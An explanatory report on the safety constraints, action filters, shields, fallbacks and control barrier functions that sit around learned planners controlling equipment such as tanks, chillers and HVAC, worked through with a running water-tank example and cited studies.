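# Safety constraints and replanning monitors around learned planners in operational decision systems

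## What is a learned planner, and what is placed around it?

A learned planner is a trained model that repeatedly proposes what an operation should do next, such as which chillers a cooling plant should run, how much stock a warehouse should order, or how a grid should route power. Because it learns from records or simulation, it can respond to patterns in weather, load and equipment that nobody wrote into a rule. This also makes it hard to trust on its own, because nobody can list in advance everything a large trained model will propose, and a bad proposal may damage equipment or leave people without cooling or power. Operators therefore use conventional software to control which proposals reach the equipment.

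### The decision cycle

Most operational systems run in rounds called decision cycles. In each cycle, sensors report the state of the equipment, the planner turns the readings into a proposal, software checks the proposal, and the equipment carries out whatever passes the check. New readings then start the next cycle.

*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning robots, describes the same loop and separates it from training. New observations can change the next action without changing the model's parameters. So when a planner's proposal changes between 10:00 and 10:15, it is usually because its input changed, not because it learned anything. The survey also notes that the world keeps changing during sensing and computation, so a proposal can be out of date before anyone acts on it.

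The planner usually chooses setpoints, which are target values such as a chilled-water temperature, and an older controller at the machine moves the valves and motors to reach them. Language models are now used at several levels of this stack. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes some that choose a thermostat or fan setting directly at every step, and others that coordinate the controllers of a production line.

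### One action, a sequence, or a written plan

Three kinds of model are called planners, and each gives the checking software something different to work with. *ThermoLLM* (Bhatt, Lin and colleagues, 2026) ran all three on the same simulated office building, which has five zones, each with a heating and a cooling setpoint.

A policy maps the current state to an action. The policy in their comparison was trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error against a numerical reward. It takes the state of the building as input and outputs ten setpoints for the next 15 minutes only.

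A planner in the narrower sense outputs a sequence of actions. MB2C, for example, uses five neural networks to predict how a building will respond. At each step, it samples 1,000 candidate sequences of setpoints, each covering 20 steps (five hours). It scores their predicted comfort and energy cost, refines the candidates over five iterations, and applies the best action.

When the learned planner is a language model, it writes its plan as text. In ThermoLLM, the model receives a text description of the building and its recent history, and returns setpoints for the next five steps with a justification for each zone.

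A policy gives the checking software a single action, so the software must produce any forecast itself. A sequence planner also supplies forecasts, but these are the same forecasts it used to choose the action. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned predictive models, notes that optimization can favor actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. This is a good reason not to use the planner's own forecast as the safety check. A policy trained inside a predictive model can have the same fault, though it is harder to see, because the policy may keep the model's biases long after it stops using the model. A written plan may also fail to parse or lack a needed number.

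MB2C and the language model both carry out only the first step of each plan, then plan again from fresh readings. Engineers call this receding-horizon control. It is sensible because forecasts become outdated, but it makes every step after the first provisional.

### A tank as a running example

A constructed example makes the definitions easier to pin down. A tank holds water at level x. In each cycle the planner chooses a refill u, customers then draw a demand d, and the result is

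next level = x + u − d.

The rules are these:

- Demand is between 0 and 10 per cycle, and the planner has to choose the refill before it is known.
- The refill is between 0 and 12, and may differ from the previous refill by at most 4.
- The level must stay at or above 20.
- Surplus water spills harmlessly, so there is no upper limit to worry about.

The tank is a simplified version of one in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017). That tank holds 100 litres of hot water and must neither overflow nor run dry. Its inflow valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

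### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint must never be broken. A soft constraint can be broken, but with a penalty. For the tank, the lower limit of 20 is a hard constraint, while wasting little water is a soft one because spilling only costs money. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) distinguishes the two by the consequences of a violation. Hard constraints suit cases where a single violation would be catastrophic, such as voltage limits in a power system, and soft constraints suit preferences and overshoots from which the system can recover.

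Constraints also differ in what they limit. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a learned controller for the chillers at two commercial sites, a successor to the one Google used in its data centers. The paper divides the controller's constraints into limits on actions, which the controller can guarantee, and limits on future observations, which require a prediction model.

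Both types of constraint occur in the tank example. The software can check by arithmetic, before acting, whether a refill lies between 0 and 12 and within 4 of the last one. Whether the level will stay within its limits also depends on demand. Suppose the level is 26, the previous refill was 6 and the proposed refill is 3. If demand turns out to be 5, the next level is 24, which is acceptable. If demand is 10, the next level is 19, which violates the hard constraint. The software therefore has to assume something about demand, and its assurance is only as reliable as that assumption. Luo and colleagues designed their controller to respect its limits on observations provided that the prediction model was correct, and found a stronger guarantee impossible in their setting.

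To check the rule about changing the refill by at most 4, the software must also remember the previous refill. Alshiekh and colleagues explicitly allow such rules. "The level never falls below 1 litre" restricts states, whereas "an opened valve stays open for at least three seconds" restricts sequences of actions. Software that records recent actions can check the second kind of rule as easily as the first.

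Looking one step ahead may still not be enough. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) gives the example of a vehicle command that causes no collision but uses up the fuel needed to finish the trip. The same problem can arise in the tank. At level 22 after a refill of 0, the tank is still within its limits, but the largest permitted refill is 4, so a demand of 10 would bring the level down to 16 and no permitted refill could prevent a violation. The safe set contains the states from which the hard constraints can be kept forever, given the assumed disturbances. An admissible action keeps the hard constraints and leaves the system in the safe set.

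### Why a penalty does not make a constraint hard

Subtracting a large penalty from the reward during training whenever the level drops below 20 is not a reliable substitute for checking the planner's decisions. Training favors behavior with a high average reward after penalties are subtracted, so the planner may still let the level drop below 20 when that brings enough reward elsewhere.

*SARC* (2026) argues that finite penalties cannot in general preserve both the original objective and a hard limit, though it does not claim that no reward could ever express a constraint. Its minimal example carries over to the tank. If a low refill earns one extra unit of reward in 999 cycles out of 1,000 and breaks the limit in the remaining one, a penalty of 500 still leaves the low refill 499 units ahead, so training favors it. A penalty above 999 would reverse this. But if the breach happens once in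 10,000 cycles, the penalty has to exceed 9,999, and the designer seldom knows the true frequency of a rare event. The reward signal also becomes numerically harder to learn from as the penalty grows. Even modest penalties are awkward to set in practice, and Luo and colleagues found it very hard to elicit specific values.

Even if someone finds the right penalty, it only shapes what the model tends to do in situations like those it was trained on. Alshiekh and colleagues consider a learner that is penalized each time it proposes an unsafe action, and conclude that the finished policy is still not guaranteed to avoid unsafe actions, so their safeguard has to stay on after training. Methods that give the learner a budget for total cost have a related weakness. *SB-TRPO* (2025) describes them as appropriate for things like wear or battery use, where a little is acceptable and only the total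 matters, but poorly suited to limits that allow no violations.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) uses the same condition, evaluated one step ahead, as both an override and a training penalty. The override blocks the action regardless of what the model has learned, while the penalty only affects what the model learns. Penalties are still useful in training because a planner that seldom proposes bad actions needs less correction, and the 2025 review recommends combining soft shaping in training with a hard filter in operation.

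### Wrapper, fallback and monitor

The wrapper is software that sits between the planner and the equipment and accepts, changes or rejects each proposal. A wrapper that changes a proposal as little as possible to make it admissible is called a safety filter. Alshiekh and colleagues, who call theirs a shield, describe placing it either before the planner, where it provides a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the planner, where it replaces an action only if that action is unsafe. Placing the shield after the planner is practical because it then works with a finished model that nobody intends to retrain, even if the model receives no information that a shield exists.

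A wrapper that can reject a planner's proposals needs a fallback, which is a simpler, trusted controller or plan that takes over when no proposal is accepted. For the tank, the fallback might be a rule that raises the refill by 4 each cycle until it reaches 12 and then holds it there. This wastes water but does no harm, because the surplus spills. In Tsai and Hariri's vehicle, the fallback keeps to the lane and slows down. How well a fallback works depends on when it starts, as the tank at level 22 shows.

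In the rest of this report, "monitor" means a program that tracks the sequence of plans and outcomes and raises an alarm, but does not choose actions. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) uses the word differently. It divides a safety filter into a safety monitor that scores the risk of a state or an intended action, a fallback policy, and a mechanism that determines when and how to apply the fallback. This report treats that risk score as part of the wrapper.

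For a wrapper on real machinery, Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, describe an air-handling test plant in Korea that a language model may adjust through a single write path. For every command the wrapper checks, in this order:

1. whether the setpoint is on the list allowed for the run;
2. whether the value lies in the permitted range;
3. whether a person has written to the plant recently;
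4. whether the change respects absolute limits, a maximum step, hourly and cumulative limits, and a waiting time between changes.

If the command passes, the wrapper writes the value and reads it back. It logs both accepted and refused commands, so the record does not depend on the model's account of its actions. After five refusals in a row, the run ends and the program that manages it restores the original setpoint.

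### One bad decision, or many acceptable ones

The checks so far deal with decisions that break a limit or make a later breach unavoidable. The refill of 3 at level 26 is an example. The failure comes from one decision at a known time, and a wrapper with correct assumptions can catch that decision before the valve moves.

An operation can also go wrong without any such decision. If the tank starts at level 60 with a steady demand of 5, and the planner chooses refills of 3, 7, 3, 7 and so on, the level alternates between 58 and 60. The level stays well above 20, every refill is between 0 and 12, and no change exceeds the permitted 4, so a wrapper that examines one proposal at a time accepts them all. But the valve moves by the maximum permitted amount every cycle for no benefit, since a constant refill of 5 would meet the demand. *The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025) calls this pattern flip-flop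 when a robot's first step alternates between two nearly equal options although nothing around it has changed.

A plan can keep changing even when the actions taken stay the same. Suppose the tank's planner publishes three refills at a time, and a supplier uses them to schedule deliveries. The plan is 5, 9, 9 in one cycle, 5, 1, 1 in the next, then 5, 9, 9 again. The tank receives 5 each cycle, but the supplier cannot tell whether to prepare for later refills of 9 or 1. Plan churn is this frequent rewriting of the next steps when nothing relevant has changed.

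Some of this can be written as ordinary constraints, as Joo and Kim do for setpoints by requiring a waiting time between changes. But a rule that forbids change will eventually block a change the operation needs, such as when demand jumps. Whether a revision is harmful depends on what has happened since the last plan, so the safeguard has to evaluate the series.

### The parts in one building

Bhatt and colleagues' language-model controller, run in simulation, combines a learned planner with a surrounding program. At the start of each 15-minute decision cycle, the program collects the current temperatures, humidity, occupancy, weather and power use, adds the last ten steps of history, and uses a graph of the building to look up how its zones, sensors and air supply connect. The language model, which is the learned planner, then writes a plan for the next 75 minutes.

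The wrapper parses the whole response. Heating setpoints must lie between 12 and 23.25 °C and cooling setpoints between 23.25 and 30 °C, and each zone's heating setpoint must be strictly below its cooling setpoint. If the format is broken, a value is missing or a limit is violated, the wrapper rejects the response and does not ask for another. A rule-based fallback then supplies setpoints clipped to the same bounds, as it does when the connection to the model fails. If the response passes, only the setpoints for the next 15 minutes reach the simulated building. The next prompt contains both the action the model generated and the action applied, so it shows any correction.

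The hard constraints here are all constraints on actions. Comfort depends on future temperatures and is optimized rather than constrained, so a plan can pass every check and still leave a room too warm. The checks also compare each setpoint with fixed bounds and with the paired setpoint in the same zone, but not with the previous plan's value for the same quarter-hour. Two successive plans could therefore contradict each other from the second step onward and both pass. The program logs delays, validation failures and the source of every action. A monitor could use this log, but someone would still have to decide which patterns should trigger an alarm.

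## Which limits can be enforced on a single decision?

The wrapper around the simulated office building rejects responses that do not parse and checks each setpoint against fixed bounds. Software can do much more with a single proposal, such as correcting several values together when they share a limit. The methods below use only the proposal, the latest readings and the last action. They do not account for later steps, so they would not prevent the failure of the tank at level 22.

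### Format and freshness

The wrapper must first check that the proposal is usable. unilabsim's *Hardware Safety Layers*, a guide to running trained policies on robots, places this check between the policy and the motor driver. The software confirms that the action has the right data type and number of values, and rejects any value that is not a finite number. This must happen before any range check because computers represent an undefined result, such as zero divided by zero, as NaN ("not a number"), and the test "is NaN greater than 80?" returns false. A rule that only rejects values above 80 therefore lets NaN through.

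A well-formed proposal can still rely on outdated readings, so the wrapper can attach the time of the readings to each proposal and reject it once its age passes a limit. Gao and colleagues note that the useful response time depends on the physical process, so readings recent enough for a stock order may be far too old for a robot's grip. If no new proposal arrives in time, a watchdog timer either holds the last safe target or puts the equipment into a safe state. Holding the last target can cause harm. For example, if the tank starts at level 60 and the wrapper holds a refill of 3 while demand runs at 10, the level falls below 20 in the sixth cycle.

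These checks take only a few comparisons and leave an accepted proposal unchanged. They guarantee that the numbers are readable and recent, but not that they are sensible. They can also reject a whole proposal because one value is missing, even when the other nine are good.

### Masking forbidden options

Some planners choose from a list of options, such as which chiller to start next. The planner scores every option, and the softmax formula converts the scores into probabilities. Masking replaces the score of each forbidden option with a very large negative number before this conversion. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four equally likely options, where forbidding one raises the other three from 25% to 33% each. If the probabilities were 50%, 30% and 20% and the wrapper forbade the first option, the others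 would rise to 60% and 40%. Masking changes the planner's choices less than the other methods here because it preserves the relative probabilities of the permitted options.

Masking guarantees that the planner will not choose an option the test marks as forbidden, but only while the mask is in place. Huang and Ontañón trained agents to harvest resources in a small strategy game. With masking, the agents reached an average return of 40 on all four map sizes. Agents penalized for invalid actions never averaged more than 1 on the three larger maps. But when the experimenters removed the mask after training, the return on the largest map fell to about 17, and the agents made around 150 invalid selections in a game of at most 200 steps.

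Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, partly explain why penalties do so badly. When training lowers an action's probability in the many states where it is invalid, the network's shared parameters also lower it in the few states where it is valid. As a result, a planner could almost never propose a reserve machine, even in an emergency that calls for one.

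Masking needs a test for every option, and the test may be slow or imperfect. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) gives the example of civil engineering, where checking one design change can require extensive simulation. Zabounidis and colleagues instead trained a network to predict validity, and their agent scored 43.2 with the predicted mask and 43.9 with the true one. This is a good result for a game, but a predicted mask can let a forbidden action through. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) describes training a factory scheduler to give invalid moves near-zero probability by itself. Even at a probability of 0.001 per 15-minute cycle, a forbidden move would occur about once every ten days.

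Even an exact test depends on its inputs. *Chance-Constrained Inspection Viewpoint Sequencing for On-Orbit Servicing via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) masks spacecraft maneuvers that would need more fuel than remains. The software computes the mask from an estimated state, and actual fuel consumption typically differs from the plan by a few percent, so a maneuver that barely passes the test may still need more fuel than the spacecraft has.

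Masks are also harder to use when one choice affects whether another is allowed. For example, two jobs may each be allowed on a machine that can take only one of them. *Logic-informed reinforcement learning for cross-domain optimization of large-scale cyber-physical systems* (2025) treats such choices as an assignment problem and finds the highest-scoring combination that respects capacity and precedence. The computing time grows with the cube of the number of options, so ten times as many options take roughly a thousand times as long.

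### Clipping and rate limits

For numerical proposals, the simplest correction is clipping:

clipped value = min(max(proposed value, lower limit), upper limit).

Clipping replaces an out-of-range value with the nearest limit, so with a range of 0 to 80, a proposed 95 becomes 80. This takes two comparisons per value and guarantees that each value lies in its own range. It also erases differences beyond the limit, since 81 and 800 both become 80, and it can change the ratio between values. If the planner outputs 160 and 40, clipping changes them to 80 and 40, and the ratio drops from 4:1 to 2:1.

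A rate limit clips the proposed value to a band around the previous one. If the previous value was 40 and the largest permitted change is 10, the new value must lie between 30 and 50. The previous value has to be the one the equipment received. If the wrapper compares each proposal with the last *proposal*, the planner can drift from 40 to 70 in small steps while a manual override holds the equipment at 40, and the equipment then jumps by 30 when the override ends. A rate limit also delays justified changes, so a move from 40 to 80 takes four cycles. It does not limit how often the planner changes its decision.

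unilabsim recommends applying the rate limit after the range clamp. This is sound for a single value with a fixed range. The previous value and the clipped value are both in range, and the rate-limited value lies between them. The argument breaks down when several values share a limit.

### Projection onto the permitted region

Suppose two sites share a capacity of 100 units and neither may take more than 80. The planner allots 70 to the first and 50 to the second. Clipping each allotment at 80 changes neither, so the total stays at 120 and breaks the shared limit. The operator could lower both individual limits to 50, but this would also forbid acceptable allotments such as 70 and 30.

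Projection instead looks for the permitted action closest to the proposal. If p is the proposal and u the action to apply, the wrapper solves:

minimize (u₁ − p₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)² + …, subject to every constraint on u.

In the example, the wrapper has to remove 20 units. Taking 10 from each site gives the smallest possible squared distance, 10² + 10² = 200, and leaves 60 and 40. Taking all 20 from one site would give 20² = 400.

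Projection guarantees that the applied action meets the stated constraints, provided that some permitted action exists and the solver finds the exact answer. A proposal that already meets them passes through unchanged. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, also assume that the permitted region is convex, so it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Convexity ensures that only one permitted action is closest to the proposal. The permitted region is not convex for a chiller that must be either off or running at 30 or more. A proposal of 15 is equally close to 0 and 30, so a tiny change in the proposal decides whether the chiller starts.

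The closest action is also not necessarily the best one. Cutting 10 units from each site takes 14% of the first site's allotment and 20% of the second's, and the formula doesn't account for which site can spare it. Operators can add weights to reflect this. If the second site's squared cut counts three times as much as the first's, the cuts become 15 and 5, leaving 55 and 45. Weights, or at least scaling, are unavoidable when the values have different units, such as degrees and kilowatts, because adding them into one distance is otherwise arbitrary.

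Projection discards information too. It maps the proposals (70, 50) and (80, 60) to the same action, (60, 40), which Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. A planner that trains behind the filter receives the same reward for both proposals, so the reward doesn't favor the one nearer the limit. A common remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the squared size of the correction. *SAGE* (2026), a method for robots that work alongside people, uses a softened projection in training but relies only on the exact projection for enforcement.

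### The safety layer of 2018

All of this assumes that somebody can write down the constraint. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, wanted to limit quantities such as a data center's temperature, where the effect of an action is not known in advance. They trained a small neural network on logged steps to estimate how sensitive each safety signal is to each part of the action. The prediction is linear in the action:

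next signal ≈ current signal + g · a,

where a is the action and g is the list of sensitivities that the network outputs for the current state. With a limit C and a proposal p, the correction has a closed form:

λ = max(0, (current signal + g · p − C) / (g · g)), and applied action = p − λg.

This formula applies to the two sites if the signal is their total load, starting from 0, with g = (1, 1) and C = 100. Then λ = (120 − 100) / 2 = 10, and the applied action is again 60 and 40. The computation is light, and Dalal and colleagues implemented it in three lines of code.

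The method assumes that at most one constraint is active, meaning that only one forces a correction. It computes λ for every constraint and corrects for the largest. Suppose the first site also has a temporary limit of 55. For this limit λ is 15, which is larger than the shared limit's 10, so the formula cuts the first site to 55 and leaves the second at 50. The total is 105, which is still over the shared limit. The correct projection is 55 and 45, which requires accounting for both constraints at once.

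Dalal and colleagues tested the layer in four simulated tasks, in which a ball or a spaceship had to stay within walls. They saw no violations in ten runs of each task, while training with penalties near the walls produced many. They had set the enforced limits slightly inside the real walls to leave room for momentum and error. This margin matters because the guarantee covers only the predicted signal. They also found that a lower prediction error did not necessarily give a better safety layer. Varied, exploratory data mattered more, which is a problem for plants whose logs mostly show cautious operation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) still uses a learned linear constraint and a closed-form projection, and warns that a mismatched model can push corrections in an inconsistent direction.

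### Why the order of steps matters

When several rules are enforced by applying simple corrections in turn, a later correction can violate a limit that an earlier one restored. Suppose two sites currently receive 40 and 60, and their allocations can change by at most 20 and 10 per cycle, respectively. The planner again proposes 70 and 50, and projection onto the shared limit of 100 gives 60 and 40. Applying the rate limits then leaves the first site at 60 but raises the second to 50, because it can fall by only 10. The total is now 110, which exceeds the shared limit.

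Reversing the order does not help. The rate limits turn 70 and 50 into 60 and 50, and projection then gives 55 and 45. The total is correct, but the second site has changed by 15, more than its rate limit allows. Projecting onto all the rules together gives 50 and 50, which satisfies every rule.

Repeating the two steps brings the total closer to the limit of 100. After successive rate-limiting steps, the total is 110, 105, 102.5 and so on, with the excess halving each round. It never reaches exactly 100, so a wrapper that stops after a fixed number of rounds leaves a small violation. In general, alternating the steps may also settle on a permitted action that is not the closest one.

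*CALOS* (Cesareo, Mengozzi and colleagues, 2026) shows the same problem in a simulated quadrotor. The wrapper has to keep the drone's tilt below 60° and make its rotational energy decay. One version enforced these conditions one after the other. When the drone was far off course, the energy step scaled the torque toward zero just when the drone needed it to recover. On an unfamiliar circular path, this version had an average sideways error of 0.352 meters, compared with 0.042 meters for a version that solved all the constraints together.

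### Many coupled constraints

When the constraints are linear, the joint projection is a quadratic program, which has a squared objective and linear constraints. Cesareo and colleagues have five constraints and three torques, so at most three independent constraints can be active at once. Their software solves the equations for each of the 26 possible combinations of active constraints and keeps the closest result that satisfies all five constraints. This removes the assumption that only one constraint is active, but it does not scale. With 50 constraints and 10 values, there would be more than 13 billion combinations.

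Solving the program exactly guarantees only the limits it includes, and only as accurately as it models them. The quadrotor's roll reached 99.9° after large initial offsets, exceeding the 60° limit even though the solver always found a solution. The program predicts the tilt with a linear approximation and includes no torque limits, and either could explain the violation. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the actuator limits into the same quadratic program as the safety constraints, which avoids the second problem.

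For larger problems, *Pinet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) refines the back-and-forth between rules. It splits the constraints into two sets that are each easy to project onto, and alternates between them in a way that converges to the closest permitted point. Grontas and colleagues tested it on problems with up to 1,000 variables, 500 equalities and 500 inequalities, and used it to plan vehicle movements with about 9,000 variables. It satisfies the equalities, but because it stops after a finite number of steps, it may slightly violate the inequalities. In the benchmarks, Grontas and colleagues accepted violations of up to 0.001. An operator can allow for this by enforcing a capacity of 99.9 when the real one is 100.

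Pinet requires convex constraints. *HardNet++* (2026) handles nonlinear ones by repeated correction, and shows that under certain smoothness conditions the violation shrinks exponentially with the number of iterations. Here too, the constraints are guaranteed to hold exactly only as the number of iterations goes to infinity, and the wrapper has to stop before then.

Grontas and colleagues describe an earlier method, RAYEN, which takes less computation than finding the closest permitted point. It moves the proposal along a straight line toward a fixed point inside the permitted region until the proposal meets the constraints. If the fixed point is 30 and 30, the proposal of 70 and 50 becomes about 56.7 and 43.3. The result respects the capacity but depends on which fixed point the designer picked.

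### Filtering candidates

If a planner produces many candidates, the wrapper can instead test each one against all the rules, discard those that fail, and apply the highest-scoring candidate that remains. Suppose the candidates are 70 and 50 (score 10), 75 and 25 (score 8), and 60 and 40 (score 7). The first breaks the capacity limit, so the wrapper chooses 75 and 25. Projection would have chosen 60 and 40, which is closer to the first candidate but scores lower than 75 and 25.

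Filtering works with any rule that software can evaluate, including rules about machines that must be off or above a minimum load. It guarantees that the chosen candidate passed the tests, but not that any candidate will pass. If each independently drawn candidate has a 1% chance of passing, a batch of 100 has no passing candidate 37% of the time, while a batch of 1,000 almost always has at least one. Each candidate needs a full check. Filtering works poorly for rules that require an exact total, because random candidates almost never match it.

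The checks can also be learned. Dalal and colleagues mention training a classifier on past data to remove unsafe options from a discrete list, though the filter is only as reliable as the classifier.

### When the rules conflict

Every method so far fails if no action is permitted. Suppose the sites receive 40 and 60 when a fault cuts the shared capacity to 60. The rate limits let the first site fall only to 20 and the second only to 50, so the lowest possible total is 70, which is above the new capacity.

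A wrapper can detect that no action satisfies every constraint before it tries to project. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) uses a small linear program to check whether any acceleration satisfies all the constraints. It has a fallback for when none does, but its safety guarantee does not cover those cases. In that situation, Cesareo and colleagues' software would apply the planner's uncorrected torque, within the motors' physical limits, though this never happened in their tests. The spacecraft planner ends the episode when its mask leaves no option, which makes sense in training, but a running plant cannot do the same.

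The alternative is to decide beforehand which rules the action may break. The wrapper adds a slack variable to each of these rules, which measures how far the action breaks it, and penalizes the slack. *ElastiQP* (2026) shows that the form of the penalty matters. Suppose the penalty weights are 10 for the capacity, 5 for the first site's rate limit and 1 for the second's, and the wrapper minimizes the total penalty before considering the proposal. If the penalty is proportional to the violation, the whole shortfall of 10 falls on the rule with the lowest weight, and the sites receive 20 and 40. If the same weights apply to squared violations, the shortfall spreads over all three rules. The sites then receive about 18.5 and 42.3, which together exceed the capacity by 0.8. Squared penalties can also cause small violations when the rules do not conflict, because the penalty for a very small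 violation is almost zero.

Weights are still an imperfect way to express priorities. At a weight of 10, the optimizer will choose a one-unit overload over breaking eleven minor rules by one unit each. If the capacity is a hard constraint, it should have no slack variable. *Proactive Hierarchical Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Prioritization in Close Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2025) keeps the constraint protecting a person's head strict when a robot arm is nearby, but lets the one protecting the hand relax at a penalty. If that penalty is too low, the robot gives up some of the hand's protection to follow its intended motion more closely.

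Ranking constraints does not help when the hard constraints themselves conflict. If both rate limits are physical limits of the machinery, the total cannot fall below 70 in this cycle, and the overload will happen whatever the weights are. In such conflicts, *Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments* (2025) minimizes the violation, which limits the damage but no longer guarantees that every constraint holds. The remedies in the quadrotor paper have to be in place before the conflict arises: applying the obstacle's constraint earlier, flying more slowly, or keeping more acceleration available.

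## How can a wrapper keep a safe next action available?

Once no permitted action exists, a wrapper can only limit the damage. To avoid this, it has to check both the immediate effects of a proposed action and which permitted actions would remain in later cycles.

### The tank, several cycles ahead

In the tank example, demand can reach 10 per cycle, the refill lies between 0 and 12 and can change by at most 4, and the level must not fall below 20. A one-step check assumes a demand of 10 and compares the resulting level with the limit. If the tank is at level 27 and the last refill was 0, a refill of 4 passes, because 27 + 4 − 10 = 21. The next refill can be at most 8, so another demand of 10 would bring the level to 21 + 8 − 10 = 19, below the limit. Both refills are the largest the rules permit, so no choice at level 27 could rule out the breach. The wrapper had to act earlier, before the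 refill dropped to 0 with so little water in the tank.

To find the lowest safe level, assume demand stays at 10 and the refill follows the best possible response, rising by 4 each cycle until it reaches 12. Let u be the refill just applied.

1. The next refill is u + 4, so the level changes by u + 4 − 10 = u − 6. If u is below 6, the tank loses 6 − u.
2. The refill after that is u + 8, so the level changes by u − 2. If u is below 2, the tank loses another 2 − u.
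3. From the third cycle on, the refill is 12, which exceeds any demand, so the level rises.

Adding the losses to the limit gives

lowest safe level = 20 + max(0, 6 − u) + max(0, 2 − u).

The lowest safe level is 28 after a refill of 0, 24 after a refill of 2, and 20 after a refill of 6 or more. Starting from 28 after a refill of 0, the worst case takes the level to 22, then 20, then back up to 22. Level 27 is unsafe after a refill of 0 but safe after a refill of 1, because the formula then gives a minimum of 26. The safe set therefore consists of pairs of a level and a refill, so a wrapper that reads only the level cannot tell whether a state is in it.

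A proposed refill is admissible if the level after the worst demand is at or above the lowest safe level for that refill. At level 30, a proposed refill of 0 is inadmissible. The level could fall to 20, which passes the one-step check but is below 28, the lowest safe level after a refill of 0. A refill of 2 is also too small, because the level could fall to 22 and the lowest safe level after that refill is 24. After a refill of 3, the level can fall only to 23, which is the lowest safe level for that refill, so the wrapper raises the proposal from 0 to 3. The same calculation gives a minimum refill of 0 at level 38, 1 at level 35, 4 at level 28 and 10 at level 20.

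### Invariant sets

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) calls a set forward invariant if a system that starts in it never leaves it. Whether a set is forward invariant depends on the controller as well as the system. A controller that always chooses a refill of 0 will eventually take the tank out of its safe set, while one that raises the refill by 4 each cycle, up to 12, never will.

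*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) defines a set as control invariant if at least one controller makes it forward invariant. For the tank, the controller must keep the tank in the set for every demand between 0 and 10. If the tank starts in such a set and the wrapper accepts only actions that keep it there, the wrapper will always have an admissible action in the next cycle.

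The safe set is the largest control invariant set within the limits, but a smaller one also keeps a safe action available. For example, if the refill is at least 10 and the level at least 20, the wrapper can hold the refill there forever and the level will never fall. A wrapper that used only this set would never let the refill drop below 10, so the tank would spill water for most of the day. A wrapper with too small a set is safe but conservative, meaning it blocks many harmless proposals.

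The tank's formula was easy to derive because more water never hurts and the best response is obvious. Most equipment is not this simple, so engineers use three main methods to find a suitable set or avoid having to describe it.

### Shields for finite systems

Alshiekh and colleagues construct their shield for systems that a finite list of states can describe. They treat safety as a game between the wrapper and its environment. In the tank, the wrapper chooses refills, the environment chooses demands, and the environment wins if the level ever falls below 20. The construction has five steps:

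1. Write the rules as an automaton, which is a list of states with the permitted moves between them. Rules about sequences of actions need extra states that record recent actions.
2. Write an abstraction of the plant, which is a coarse finite model that includes everything the plant might do.
3. Combine the two into one game, in which each state is a pair of a rule state and a plant state.
4. Start with all the states that obey the rules. Delete every state in which each available action could lead outside the remaining states, and repeat until no more states need deleting. The remaining states are the winning region.
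5. In operation, accept an action only if all its possible results lie in the winning region.

With whole numbers and a capacity of 100, the tank has 81 permitted levels and 13 possible refills, which makes 1,053 states. The first pass of step 4 deletes 21 of them, such as level 25 after a refill of 0, because the next level could be 19. The second pass deletes three more: levels 26 and 27 after a refill of 0, and level 25 after a refill of 1. From each of these, the worst demand leads to a state that the first pass deleted. The third pass deletes nothing, and the remaining 1,029 states match the formula.

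Alshiekh and colleagues apply this kind of calculation to a hot-water tank whose valve must hold each setting for three seconds. Water leaves at up to 1 litre per second and enters at up to 2 litres per second when the valve is open. Their game has 602 states, and a computer built the shield in less than a second. The shield does not let the valve open above a level of 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and take the tank to 99. When the level gets too low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres between the valve closing and being allowed to open again. Both thresholds follow from the rules and the flow rates, and nobody programmed them in.

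The shield also provably interferes as rarely as possible. It blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the abstraction could then break the rules, whatever actions followed. This guarantee doesn't limit how much the shield changes the proposed action. The basic version substitutes whichever safe action the designer fixed in advance, so at level 30 it might replace a refill of 0 with 4 when 3 would be enough. If the planner ranks several actions, the shield applies the highest-ranked safe one instead.

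The guarantee covers only behavior that the abstraction includes. If the plant does something else, such as drawing 13 units when the assumed maximum is 10, the game counts as a win for the wrapper because the guarantee assumes a correct model. A shield that followed this rule literally would then permit every action. An operator should treat this state as an alarm and switch to a fallback.

Shields become impractical when there are too many states. Three connected tanks of this size would have more than a billion combined states. A coarse abstraction can help, because the shield needs only the quantities that appear in the rules. In one experiment, Alshiekh and colleagues shielded an agent that played a submarine game using screen images as input. The shield used only the depth, the oxygen supply and the number of divers collected, and it prevented every violation without reducing the agent's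 score.

### Control barrier functions

For continuous systems, a function h of the state can replace the list of states. It is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside, so its value measures the remaining margin. Ames and colleagues trace the idea to a 1940s theorem by Mitio Nagumo, which states that if h is smooth and its slope is not zero on the boundary, the set is invariant exactly when h does not decrease there.

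Nagumo's condition says nothing about how to behave inside the set. Some later methods required that h never decrease anywhere, which is stricter than necessary. In the tank, this would forbid any use of stored water. A control barrier function allows the margin to shrink, but more slowly as it gets smaller:

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. A common choice is α(h) = γh, with γ a positive constant. When the margin reaches zero, the condition becomes Nagumo's.

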